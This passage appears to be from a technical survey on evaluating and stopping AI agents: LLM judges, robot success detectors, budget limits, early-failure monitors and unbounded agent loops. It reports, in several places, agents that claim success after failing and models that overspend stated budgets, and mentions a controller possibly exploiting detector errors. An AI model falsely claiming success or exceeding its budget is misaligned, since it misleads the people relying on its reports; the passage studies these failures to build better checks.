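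The choice of judge model does not explain the gap. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone runs, about half of them successful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge in Advani's study, was right about 86.0% of the 931 runs with a simple prompt. GPT-4o, which scored at most 0.545 on the customer-service runs, reached 0.76 on the in-house web runs when Rosset and colleagues used it to run the Universal Verifier. The model still makes some difference. One method's accuracy on the phone runs ranged from 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 90.6% with GPT-5 mini.

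A better rubric might have helped. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that rubric design accounted for about half of their verifier's improvement in κ. Advani tested a checklist of five general criteria, which brought no judge above 0.576, but did not test a carefully built rubric for each task. The phone results suggest that a rubric can also do harm. The simple judge had no rubric and was given 48 screenshots spread across the run, and no purpose-built method was significantly more accurate with any of the five models. A method in which a model first split each task into necessary states was 3 to 13 points less accurate than the simple judge. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens. None of these methods had all the Universal Verifier's safeguards, so the results do not contradict Rosset and colleagues, but they suggest that a complicated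 judge needs testing against a simple one.

Missing evidence explains at most part of the problem. Advani's judges could read the agent's tool results, but when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only those results and the customer's requests, the best AUROC was 0.605. Adding the expected actions did not solve the problem either. However, the judges could not query the database, and the gains in *AJ-Bench* suggest that this would have helped.

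Models can also judge some tool-using tasks well. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), where agents work with images and call tools, four judges from different model families agreed substantially with the majority of three annotators on 100 runs. The strictest judge passed only two of the 56 runs that people had marked as failures. But people can miss the same problems as a judge, as the Browserbase annotators did. tau2-bench instead checks the final state with a program. Programs also make mistakes, as the scripts in OSWorld-Verified did, but an agent's confident tone is not usually the cause.

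The choice of runs probably explains more of the gap than any of these. In Advani's main comparison, every failed run ended with a claim of success. The other collections also contain runs where the agent gave up, ran out of steps or left obvious gaps. In AgentRewardBench, 707 of the 1,302 runs went over the step budget, and people labelled 94% of those as failures, so a judge could get most of them right by counting steps. Advani's judges rated an honest failure as more likely to have failed than a false success in 70% to 82% of pairs.

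A judge that decides whether a live run may stop often faces the harder kind of case. The `/goal` evaluator, for example, gives its verdict when the agent finishes a turn, often with a message saying that the work is complete. Agreement measured across all kinds of runs therefore tends to overstate how well a judge makes this decision. To learn how far to trust a judge, a developer should test it on runs in which the agent claimed success, and have a program or a careful person check what actually happened.

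## Success detectors for robots

A success detector is a model that decides from images, video or a recorded run whether a task was accomplished. A program can check a database to confirm that a customer-service agent issued a refund, but there is no such record when a robot puts a cup on a shelf. The robot's joint sensors show where its arm went, but not whether the cup is standing or lying on its side. The robot has to infer this from camera images, and sometimes from the force it measures when objects touch.

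In a simulator, software can check success directly because it can read the exact position of every object. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which tests robot control models on simulated household tasks, gives each subgoal a condition on the simulator's state and moves to the next subgoal once that condition holds.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used separate checks for block placement in simulation and on a real robot arm. In simulation, one block counted as placed on another if its true position was higher and within 4 cm horizontally. On the real arm, an object-recognition model drew a box around the block in the camera image, and software estimated the block's position from the centre of the box. The placement counted if this estimate was within 3 cm of the intended spot. That limit was loose for blocks 4 cm wide, but a tighter one would have rejected some good placements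 because the centre of the box was often not the centre of the block.

### How early planners ended a task

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. Their system, SayCan, scores every skill at each step:

score = P(skill is a useful next step | request, earlier steps) × P(skill will succeed | current state)

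SayCan scores each of a robot's skills by combining two probabilities. A language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a model trained on the robot's skills estimates how likely the robot is to complete it. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill and repeats the process until the option "done" scores highest. The language model's input lists the skills the robot has tried, but not whether they worked. SayCan planned 11 of 15 long requests correctly in a mock kitchen. Most failures on long requests occurred because the language model ended the plan early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

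Huang and colleagues added the outcome of each skill to the text that the language model reads, so that the model could order a retry. This raised a kitchen robot's success rate from 30.8% to 48.7%. On drawer tasks, the feedback made a difference only when people deliberately made skills fail, raising the success rate from 0% to 44.4%.

Their simulated tests also show how much a good stopping rule can matter. CLIPort, a control model that never stops by itself, succeeded at 24% of simple pick-and-place tasks when it ran for a fixed 15 steps. It succeeded at 74% when an oracle stopped it as soon as the task was complete. In the fixed-length runs, CLIPort had apparently often finished the task and then spoiled it by continuing.

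Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, tuned a general model to detect success. They took Flamingo, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text), and trained it on clips that people had labelled. For each clip, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether the robot had completed the task. They measured its performance by balanced accuracy:

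balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected)

For a detector that only accepts or rejects, this equals AUROC, so one that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Detectors built for each task scored 98% to 99% at judging whether a robot had inserted gears, and Flamingo scored 94% to 96%. With the camera on the other side, the purpose-built detectors fell to between 51% and 78%, while Flamingo still scored about 90%. Flamingo did worse on unfamiliar instructions in a simulated house, scoring 59.3%, compared with 49.9% for a purpose-built detector.

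### How RoboJev reaches a verdict

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a detector released in October 2026. It receives the task instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera's video, and the last frame from any other camera. Using only final frames lowered its AUROC on unfamiliar laboratories and robots from 0.890 to 0.776.

Chen trained an existing vision-language model, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 recorded attempts. Most came from robotics research collections, and 10,216 were public videos that other models had labelled. Chen kept one of these public videos only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were both at least 90% sure of the same verdict and Claude Opus 5.5 either agreed or had given no verdict. This removes many doubtful labels, but not mistakes that all the models share. Chen also created failure examples by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

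To judge an attempt, RoboJev computes a score for each of two possible answers, z_true and z_false, and converts them into a probability of success. Leaving out two negligible correction terms, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false) / 0.9))

If "true" scores 1.8 higher than "false", p is about 0.88. Chen chose the constant 0.9 to fit the probabilities to the outcomes of a separate set of attempts. In the reported tests, an attempt counts as a success if p is at least 0.5. In a task where the robot had to put a ring on a peg, RoboJev gave a successful attempt a probability of 0.995 and a failed one 0.022.

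A verdict takes about 0.26 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. At Chen's rental price, 1,000 verdicts cost about $0.19, not counting the cost of handling the video.

### What a wrong verdict costs

During a run, a success detector's judgment determines what the robot does next, whereas an error on an old recording only mislabels it. If the detector accepts a failed subtask, the robot starts the next one in a scene that doesn't match the plan. If it rejects a successful subtask, the robot tries again, which wastes time and may undo the result, for example by knocking over a cup it has just placed.

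The threshold should reflect these costs. Let C_fp be the cost of accepting a failure and C_fn the cost of rejecting a success. Accepting is the cheaper choice on average when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn, which means

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If moving on after a failure is four times as bad as retrying needlessly, the robot should move on only when the probability that the subtask succeeded is above 0.8.

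This rule depends on accurate probabilities. RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 3.2 percentage points on a robot arm it had trained on, and by 14.8 points on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where they were often too low. Anyone using RoboJev on a new robot therefore needs some labelled attempts from that robot to set the threshold. Chen has not tested RoboJev in a live controller, and warns that a controller could exploit its errors or end an attempt too early.

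Some systems add a second condition to avoid counting failures as successes. In the kitchen experiments, one of Huang and colleagues' detectors compared the first and last images with the name of the skill. If the estimated likelihood of success was high enough, another model picked the skill that best explained the change between the images, and the attempt passed only if this was the intended skill. The planner in *GraphPoint* (2026) moves on when predicted progress exceeds 0.9 on two consecutive calls. Requiring two calls guards against a momentary error but not a persistent one, such as when the camera angle makes an empty gripper look full.

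The detector also has to recognise success at the right time. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to uncover a block and then cover it again. An image of the block with its cover beside it could show the end of the first subtask or the start of the second. The paper's system, Orchestra, has a separate evaluator that estimates progress on the current subtask each time the robot plans a movement. When the evaluator predicts that the subtask is complete, Orchestra discards the planned movement and starts the next subtask.

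The evaluator switched subtasks on time in 77.0% of 500 cases with one camera frame and in 96.6% with six recent frames. If the switches were independent, a robot with ten subtasks would make all ten switches on time in about 7% of jobs with one frame and 71% with six. The job's success rate could be higher, since a slightly late switch may do no harm.

### FailBench: detectors on unfamiliar data

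*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested how well detectors work beyond the data they were developed on. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed, about three-quarters of them naturally. Most of the other failures were staged by people or created by altering recordings or labels, which can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise.

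The 13 detectors tested were six general vision-language models, two models trained for robot work, and five specialised failure detectors. Each received the instruction and the images or video, then classified the attempt as a success or a failure. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75. The averages cover 13 sources and exclude a fourteenth that contains only failures.

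The benchmark did not include the newest general models, but Chen's results suggest that they may not do much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.9% on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, though they saw only four frames of each attempt.

Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source. The detectors did worst on REASSEMBLE, a collection in which a robot arm assembles and takes apart small components on a board. They averaged 0.52 there, close to guessing, and none scored above 0.60.

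Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the low scores to contact tasks, where success can be hard to see. A dropped apple is obvious, but the difference between a fully inserted peg and one that stops just short may occupy only a few dozen pixels. The evidence for this explanation is informal, because they inspected a small share of the errors by hand and did not label the whole benchmark by type of failure. The small parts and unfamiliar board may also have made REASSEMBLE difficult. Four of the benchmark's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the detectors used these recordings, so the benchmark does not measure how much contact sensors would help.

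### A bias towards success

On the source that contains only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised just 40% of them. To look for an explanation, the researchers read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest model whose reasoning they could read. It often noted a doubt but still answered "success". In one attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the model also answered "success" when one camera made some grapes look as if the gripper held them, although two other cameras showed them still on the table.

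Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its verdict was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464), perhaps because it reasoned longer about harder cases.

The robot agents in RUIBench also tended to claim success when they had failed. A detector with the same bias is a poor safeguard, since it is likely to accept some of these false claims. Two of the specialised detectors, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, had the opposite bias and answered "failure" almost regardless of the input.

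### Specialised detectors did worse

Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors, each with the general model it was built from. All five scored lower than their base models, although two of the differences were tiny.

| Specialised detector | Its balanced accuracy | Its base model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
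| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Training made Guardian much better than its base model on familiar data, the two sources that its developers had released. On the other 11 sources, it did worse after training, with a score of 0.596 compared with the base model's 0.639.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSense-Calvin-3B, a model built to detect when a robot competently does the wrong thing, such as turning a block right instead of left. The researchers created examples of failure by pairing successful recordings with other instructions of the same kind. They tuned a small vision-language model on these examples, then attached three classifiers to its inner layers. The classifiers and the model vote on each verdict.

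I-FailSense was right about 90% of the time on simulated data like its training data. On real recordings, the same version was right 56% to 62% of the time, depending on the number of cameras. Retraining the classifiers on real recordings raised this to 74%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL, a larger general model that had no such training. I-FailSense also caught 89% of failures in a different simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

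RoboFAC-7B's developers reported an ordinary accuracy of 80.6% on 960 failures and 244 successes, but always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7%. FailBench tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same collection. The model rejected all the failures but also 28 of the successes, so its balanced accuracy was ½ × (30/30 + 2/30), or 0.53.

### Cropping to the relevant region

Cropping the images helped more than specialised training. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. Software cropped the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, and the same model then judged the attempt. Its average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

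The largest gain from cropping was 10.7 points, on a simulated source. On REASSEMBLE, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. In further tests with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the crop rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop reduced the gain. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions, which would explain why it helped so little with contact.

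### Does RoboJev transfer better?

RoboJev is also a specialised detector. Its best result, a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 attempts with the SO-101 robot arm, is far above any average in FailBench. But those attempts came from the same collection as some of its training data, and six of the eight tasks appeared in training. The table compares RoboJev with its base model, JEV-27B-VL, given the same images.

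| Test attempts | RoboJev | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| All SO-101 attempts (268) | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| SO-101 tasks absent from its robot training (80) | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots (459) | 78.2% | 79.4% |

RoboJev's advantage shrinks as the attempts become less like its training data, and disappears on unfamiliar laboratories and robots. Its AUROC there was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for its base model, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other specialised detectors became worse than their base models, but RoboJev did not clearly do so. The loss of its advantage fits the warning in FailBench that a detector's results on familiar data can greatly overstate its reliability elsewhere.

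One possible reason is that Chen penalised RoboJev during training for departing from the base model's answers on some of the data. A version trained without this penalty had an AUROC of only 0.847. But Chen trained each version only once, so part of that difference may be chance.

FailBench did not test RoboJev, and evaluating RoboJev on the whole benchmark would not be fair. The model was trained on data from three of FailBench's sources: ArmnetBench, RoboArena and RoboReward. Its test on unfamiliar laboratories and robots also used a collection that FailBench samples, and Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model.

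A better comparison would run RoboJev and its base model, JEV-27B-VL, with the same frames and prompt on FailBench sources that Chen did not use. RH20T, REASSEMBLE, PhAIL and RoboFAC are not among RoboJev's listed training sources, and together they supply 564 attempts with video. If RoboJev scored higher than the base model, some of what it learned in training would transfer to new robots, but if it scored lower, users with other robots would be better off with the base model. The REASSEMBLE attempts would also show whether the training improved how RoboJev judges contact.

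## Step limits, token budgets and knowing when to give up

Tests, judge models and success detectors check whether a task is finished. If it isn't, the agent or the system running it still has to decide how much more work to put in.

Suppose the CSV agent has built an export that works for ordinary reports but crashes on the largest ones. It has spent $12 on model calls. Cost could end its run in three ways:

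- The harness enforces a limit of $15 and halts the run there, whatever the agent is doing.
- The developer tells the agent to spend no more than $15, and the agent has to plan its work to fit.
- The agent concludes that another attempt would cost more than it is likely to be worth, and stops with money left.

An enforced limit works even if the agent ignores it, so builders also use one as a defence against endless loops. To guarantee the limit, the harness has to check it before each model call. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, do this in a method for answering single reasoning questions. Let B be the budget in tokens, C the tokens already used, P the length of the next prompt and L the longest reply allowed. The call goes ahead only if

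C + P + L ≤ B.

If 2,700 tokens of a 4,000-token budget have been used, a call with a 500-token prompt and a reply of up to 1,024 tokens could bring the total to 4,224, so the method does not make the call.

A token limit does not cap what an agent spends through its actions. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which covers the model's own computation, from its external budget, which covers the money, time or stock that its actions commit. An agent managing a warehouse could order $100,000 of goods in a 50-token reply.

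### What an exhausted budget shows

When a run hits its limit, we know only that the agent had not stopped by then. It may have met the goal without reporting it, like the agent that turned on a lamp and kept moving. It may also have been one edit away from a working export, or attempting something impossible.

Most such runs fail, as they did in AgentRewardBench, but a failed run does not show that the task was impossible. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found that their larger trained agents solved more tasks in simulated apps as the step limit rose, even past the highest limit used in training. These agents could therefore have solved some of the tasks they failed under a tight limit if they had been given more steps.

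Running out of budget is not evidence of success either. If Chang and colleagues' method has too few tokens left for another call while it is still generating answers, it returns the most common answer so far.

### When more work is worth its cost

An agent that can choose when to stop should continue while

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that it will succeed within the remaining budget, V is the value of success, and c is the expected further cost.

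Suppose a working export for the largest reports is worth $20 to the developer, and another attempt would cost $3 and has a 10% chance of success. The attempt is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2 on average, which is less than the $3 cost, so the agent should stop. It should continue only if the chance of success is above 3/20, or 15%.

The rule doesn't include the $12 already spent. If the agent stops, the developer has lost $12. If it continues, the average result is $2 − $3 − $12, a loss of $13. Continuing is $1 worse on average, no matter how much the agent has already spent.

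Past failures are still evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The first attempt then has a 27.5% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to about 20.5%, and after two to about 14.8%. If each attempt costs $3 and success is worth $20, the agent should stop after two failures, because a third attempt would cost more than its expected value.

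The rule uses the expected further cost, which can be much lower than the maximum. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fault is fixable, and the agent can find out whether it is by first spending $0.50 on a diagnosis. If the fault is fixable, the agent spends the other $2.50 on a repair that is certain to work. Otherwise it stops. The chance of success, the value and the maximum cost are the same as before, but the expected cost is now $0.50 + 0.1 × $2.50 = $0.75. This is less than $2, so the agent should run the diagnosis.

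### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

An agent that considers only its next step may stop when several steps together would be worthwhile. For example, when an agent is repairing a broken CSV export, reading the CSV library's documentation uses tokens and can't fix the export by itself, but it may still be the right first step.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, work this out for a related decision, which is how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. Extra tools cost money, take up context and may expose private data. A separate program ranks the tools by likely relevance, and the method decides how far down the list to go. For a set of tools A, the payoff is

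U(A) = (1 if A contains every tool the task needs, otherwise 0) − λ × (total cost of A),

where λ converts tool costs into units of task value.

Suppose a refund requires two tools, one to look up the customer and one to look up the order, and each tool lowers the payoff by 0.12. The payoff is 0 with no tools, −0.12 with one and 0.76 with both. A rule that compares the current payoff only with the next one would stop at zero tools. Comparing the current payoff with the best payoff at any later stopping point avoids this mistake.

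Feng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make that longer comparison, using past tasks for which they knew the necessary tools. They gave mistakes more weight in training when they lost more payoff. On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, the classifier's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.513 for the best possible stopping points. Giving every task the same number of tools scored 0.277, and a method that stopped once it was confident the current tools were enough scored 0.352. That method's weakness is that low confidence is a poor reason to continue when the next tool is expensive or unlikely to help.

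In live tests, the classifier gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools, 37% fewer than full access. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% with all seven tools, a difference that may be due to chance. The classifier chooses the tools before any of them runs, so it can't use their results. An agent deciding whether to give up partway through a task can use such results, but it also has to estimate p and c as it goes.

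### BAGEN: predicting the remaining cost

Lin and colleagues published BAGEN in June 2026 to measure how well agents make these estimates. It works in three stages:

1. An agent attempts a task, and the researchers record each turn, its cost and the outcome.
2. They replay the record up to each turn except the last and ask the same model how much more budget the task needs. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or answers "impossible".
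3. They compare each answer with what the run went on to spend and whether it succeeded within its budget.

"Impossible" here means the agent can't finish within the budget. A puzzle that needs 3,000 tokens is impossible under a limit of 2,500, even though the reachability indicator R would be 1.

For a run that succeeds, an interval scores 0 if it misses the true remaining cost, R_k. Otherwise its score is

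max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R_k).

If the run needs another 1,000 tokens, an interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. An interval from 0 to 2,000 also contains the true value but scores 0, because it is too wide to be useful.

The tasks come from four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, it answers questions that require several searches, and in SWE-bench, it works on software issues. In Warehouse, it runs a simulated business under limits on money, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

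Models' skill at a task correlated only weakly with their skill at predicting its cost (about 0.35). On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most issues (71.9%), but only 30.3% of its predicted cost intervals contained the true cost. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8% of issues, and 44.3% of its intervals contained the true cost.

The models were also too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Both errors make an agent continue too long. In the $20 example, an agent that expects the next attempt to cost $1 when it will actually cost $3 will go ahead, since $2 is more than $1.

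### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues then used the recorded runs to test a simple policy of stopping as soon as the model answered "impossible". The policy would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | All four | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
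|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% |

Warehouse, a business game, contributes the largest savings but is also the most artificial test. The game has no natural point of success, so Lin and colleagues paired each recorded run with a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs would fail. The agents had not been working towards those targets. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms, in which a model answered "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed.

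The SWE-bench results are more encouraging for coding agents. The policy saved 7% to 51% of the tokens in failed runs, and none of the five models raised a false alarm in 512 checks each. However, each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs. The savings also don't account for the tokens a live agent would use to get an estimate at every turn.

### Predicting failure from outside the agent

A separate monitor can watch for failure using less compute than the agent or a large judge model. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on finished coding runs, labelling the earlier steps of each run with its final outcome. A run that used a lot of compute but eventually passed its tests counted as a success, so the monitor learned to predict failure rather than excessive compute use. The monitor reads the agent's three latest actions and their results at step 5 and every third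 step after that, and stops the run if the predicted risk of failure is high enough.

Such a monitor saves money only if it avoids more cost than it adds. Let g be the share of running cost that it avoids, m its own cost as a share of the full running cost, and r the share of successful runs that it stops by mistake. Then

cost per solved task with the monitor / cost without it = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

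Using a monitor to stop runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if the percentage of running cost it avoids is greater than the cost of its checks, as a percentage of the original total, plus the percentage of successful runs it stops. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, it avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks cost 44.9% of the original total and it stopped 4.3% of the successful runs, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

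The table gives the results for the main version of the small monitor on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has longer and more expensive tasks.

| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
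| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

A lower cost per solved task does not necessarily make the user better off, because it leaves out what a solved task is worth. Running all 425 Verified tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44. The published rates imply that the monitor saved about $1.55 and lost three solved tasks. Unless the user tries those tasks again, the monitor is worth using in this case only if a solved task is worth less than about 50 cents. On SWE-bench Pro with the same agent, the monitor stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

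*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose what share of successful runs must be allowed to finish. At 90%, the method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best method with a single check. It relies on the model's internal activity, so it can't monitor models available only through a company's interface.

A harness can also end a run without abandoning the task. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ended coding runs that were likely to fail and started again with the earlier edits available. This raised the share of issues that Qwen3.6-27B resolved on SWE-bench Verified from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from keeping the partial work. A harness that gives up on a run should therefore save the run's edits.

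### Telling agents what their actions cost

A simpler approach is to tell the agent its budget and the prices, then let it decide. Wu, Lee and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *To Call or Not to Call* that this does not reliably reduce tool calls. They gave models 500 requests for facts about people, places and other subjects, and a notional budget of $10,000 for web searches. They varied the price of a search so that the budget covered from 1% to 100% of the requests.

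Most models searched less as the price of a search rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to it most closely. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B barely responded to the price, and Gemma3-27B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50. When the prompt only implied the cost, no model stayed within the budget.

The models also chose poorly which requests to search for, so an agent can waste searches even when it stays within its budget. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 for factual accuracy without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where that helped, on 39% of requests.

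A model's internal activity often predicted when it needed help better than its own statements did. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on this activity to rank requests by need. When searches were limited to 40% of requests, this raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

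Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether training works better than instructions alone. They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on AppWorld's simulated apps and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. Each agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. The AppWorld budgets limited steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of limit.

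This information was not enough for the untrained models. With a limit of 36 steps, the 9B model finished 37% of AppWorld tasks successfully within budget, and the 4B model finished 19%. Agents trained with a reward only for task success did better, but still often exceeded the budget.

The researchers compared eleven training rewards, ten of which took the budget into account. The table describes six of these. The last column gives the average gap between each reward and the best one at each budget, in percentage points of success within budget.

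| Reward | How it treats spending | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Subtracts up to 0.5 based on how often the agent overspends at that budget, and up to 0.5 for the size of the overspend | 2.92 |
| Gate | Gives 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Subtracts a penalty for spending from the first action | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Subtracts a smoothly growing penalty once the agent is over budget | 3.82 |
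| Gate-Neg | Gives −1 for any overspending, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| Trunc | Halts the run at the limit and rewards only success by then | 7.56 |

Trunc and Gate both reward only success within budget, but Trunc stops the agent at the limit during training, while Gate lets it continue. With Gate, the agent can then learn from the actions that took it over budget, which may explain Gate's better results. Trunc uses less compute in training, however, because the agent generates fewer tokens.

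Gate-Neg agents were generally the most likely to stay within budget when nothing enforced the limit, but they solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. Gate-Neg therefore suits runs without an enforced limit, while Dual or Gate is a better choice when the harness will stop the run.

The 9B agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a limit of 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at any limit.

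The better rewards still helped with budgets that the agents had not seen in training, and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. Learning to estimate remaining budgets seems to transfer less well. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues trained small models to do this, and the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on a different task. The comparison is rough, because agents act by writing Python code in both ASTRA and AppWorld.

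Keeping to a budget is also different from knowing when to give up. Under Gate, an agent that fails within its limit gets 0 however many steps it used, so it has no reason to abandon a hopeless task early. Gate-Neg gives it a reason to stop before the limit, but no reason to stop any earlier. Linear-Cost penalizes each further step, as the stopping rule requires. But Lamb and colleagues' main measures give no credit for unspent budget, so they don't show whether agents trained this way give up at the right time.

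## Endless loops and needless revision

An agent can run too long even when it has plenty of budget left. The software around the model may lack a working limit, the agent may repeat an action that keeps failing, or it may keep revising a good result until it gets worse. A step limit eventually ends any such run, but the builder still won't know from the limit alone which of these problems occurred.

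### Loops that nothing bounds

In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues describe a fault they call an infinite agentic loop, in which a program keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents and no effective limit covers the repeated path. The no-tool-call rule may still allow the program to exit, but nothing guarantees that the model will trigger it.

One case comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the program adds a message telling it to respond with "a real output" and calls it again. Retries have no cap, so a model that kept sending empty replies would keep the loop going. The conversation also grows with each retry, and the model has to read all of it on every call. If a conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the model reads 5.45 million tokens over 100 rounds,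 compared with 500,000 if the conversation stayed the same length.

Most agent frameworks offer limits, but developers leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. If an outer loop restarts the CSV agent until an evaluator approves its work, a limit of 20 turns on the agent does not limit the number of restarts.

Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, that looks for such loops in source code without running it:

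1. It translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks into a common description of loops, model and tool calls, stored data, exits and limits.
2. It links these into a graph and searches for cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they started.
3. It keeps cycles that an agent can reach and that make costly calls or enlarge the stored data. It drops harmless ones, such as code that reads a list page by page.
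4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and can only remove them.

The first four steps produced 340 candidates from 6,549 public Python projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74. The researchers read the code for all 74 and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

| Where the limit was missing | Loops | Projects |
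|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation to other agents, or repeated evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The affected projects are only 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more loops when they checked alerts from two other methods, and IAL-Scan cannot interpret every custom stopping rule. A confirmed loop is one that the code allows to run forever, but the researchers did not observe these agents doing so. Triggering one might take an unusual model failure or an attacker who supplies a document that makes a tool fail every time.

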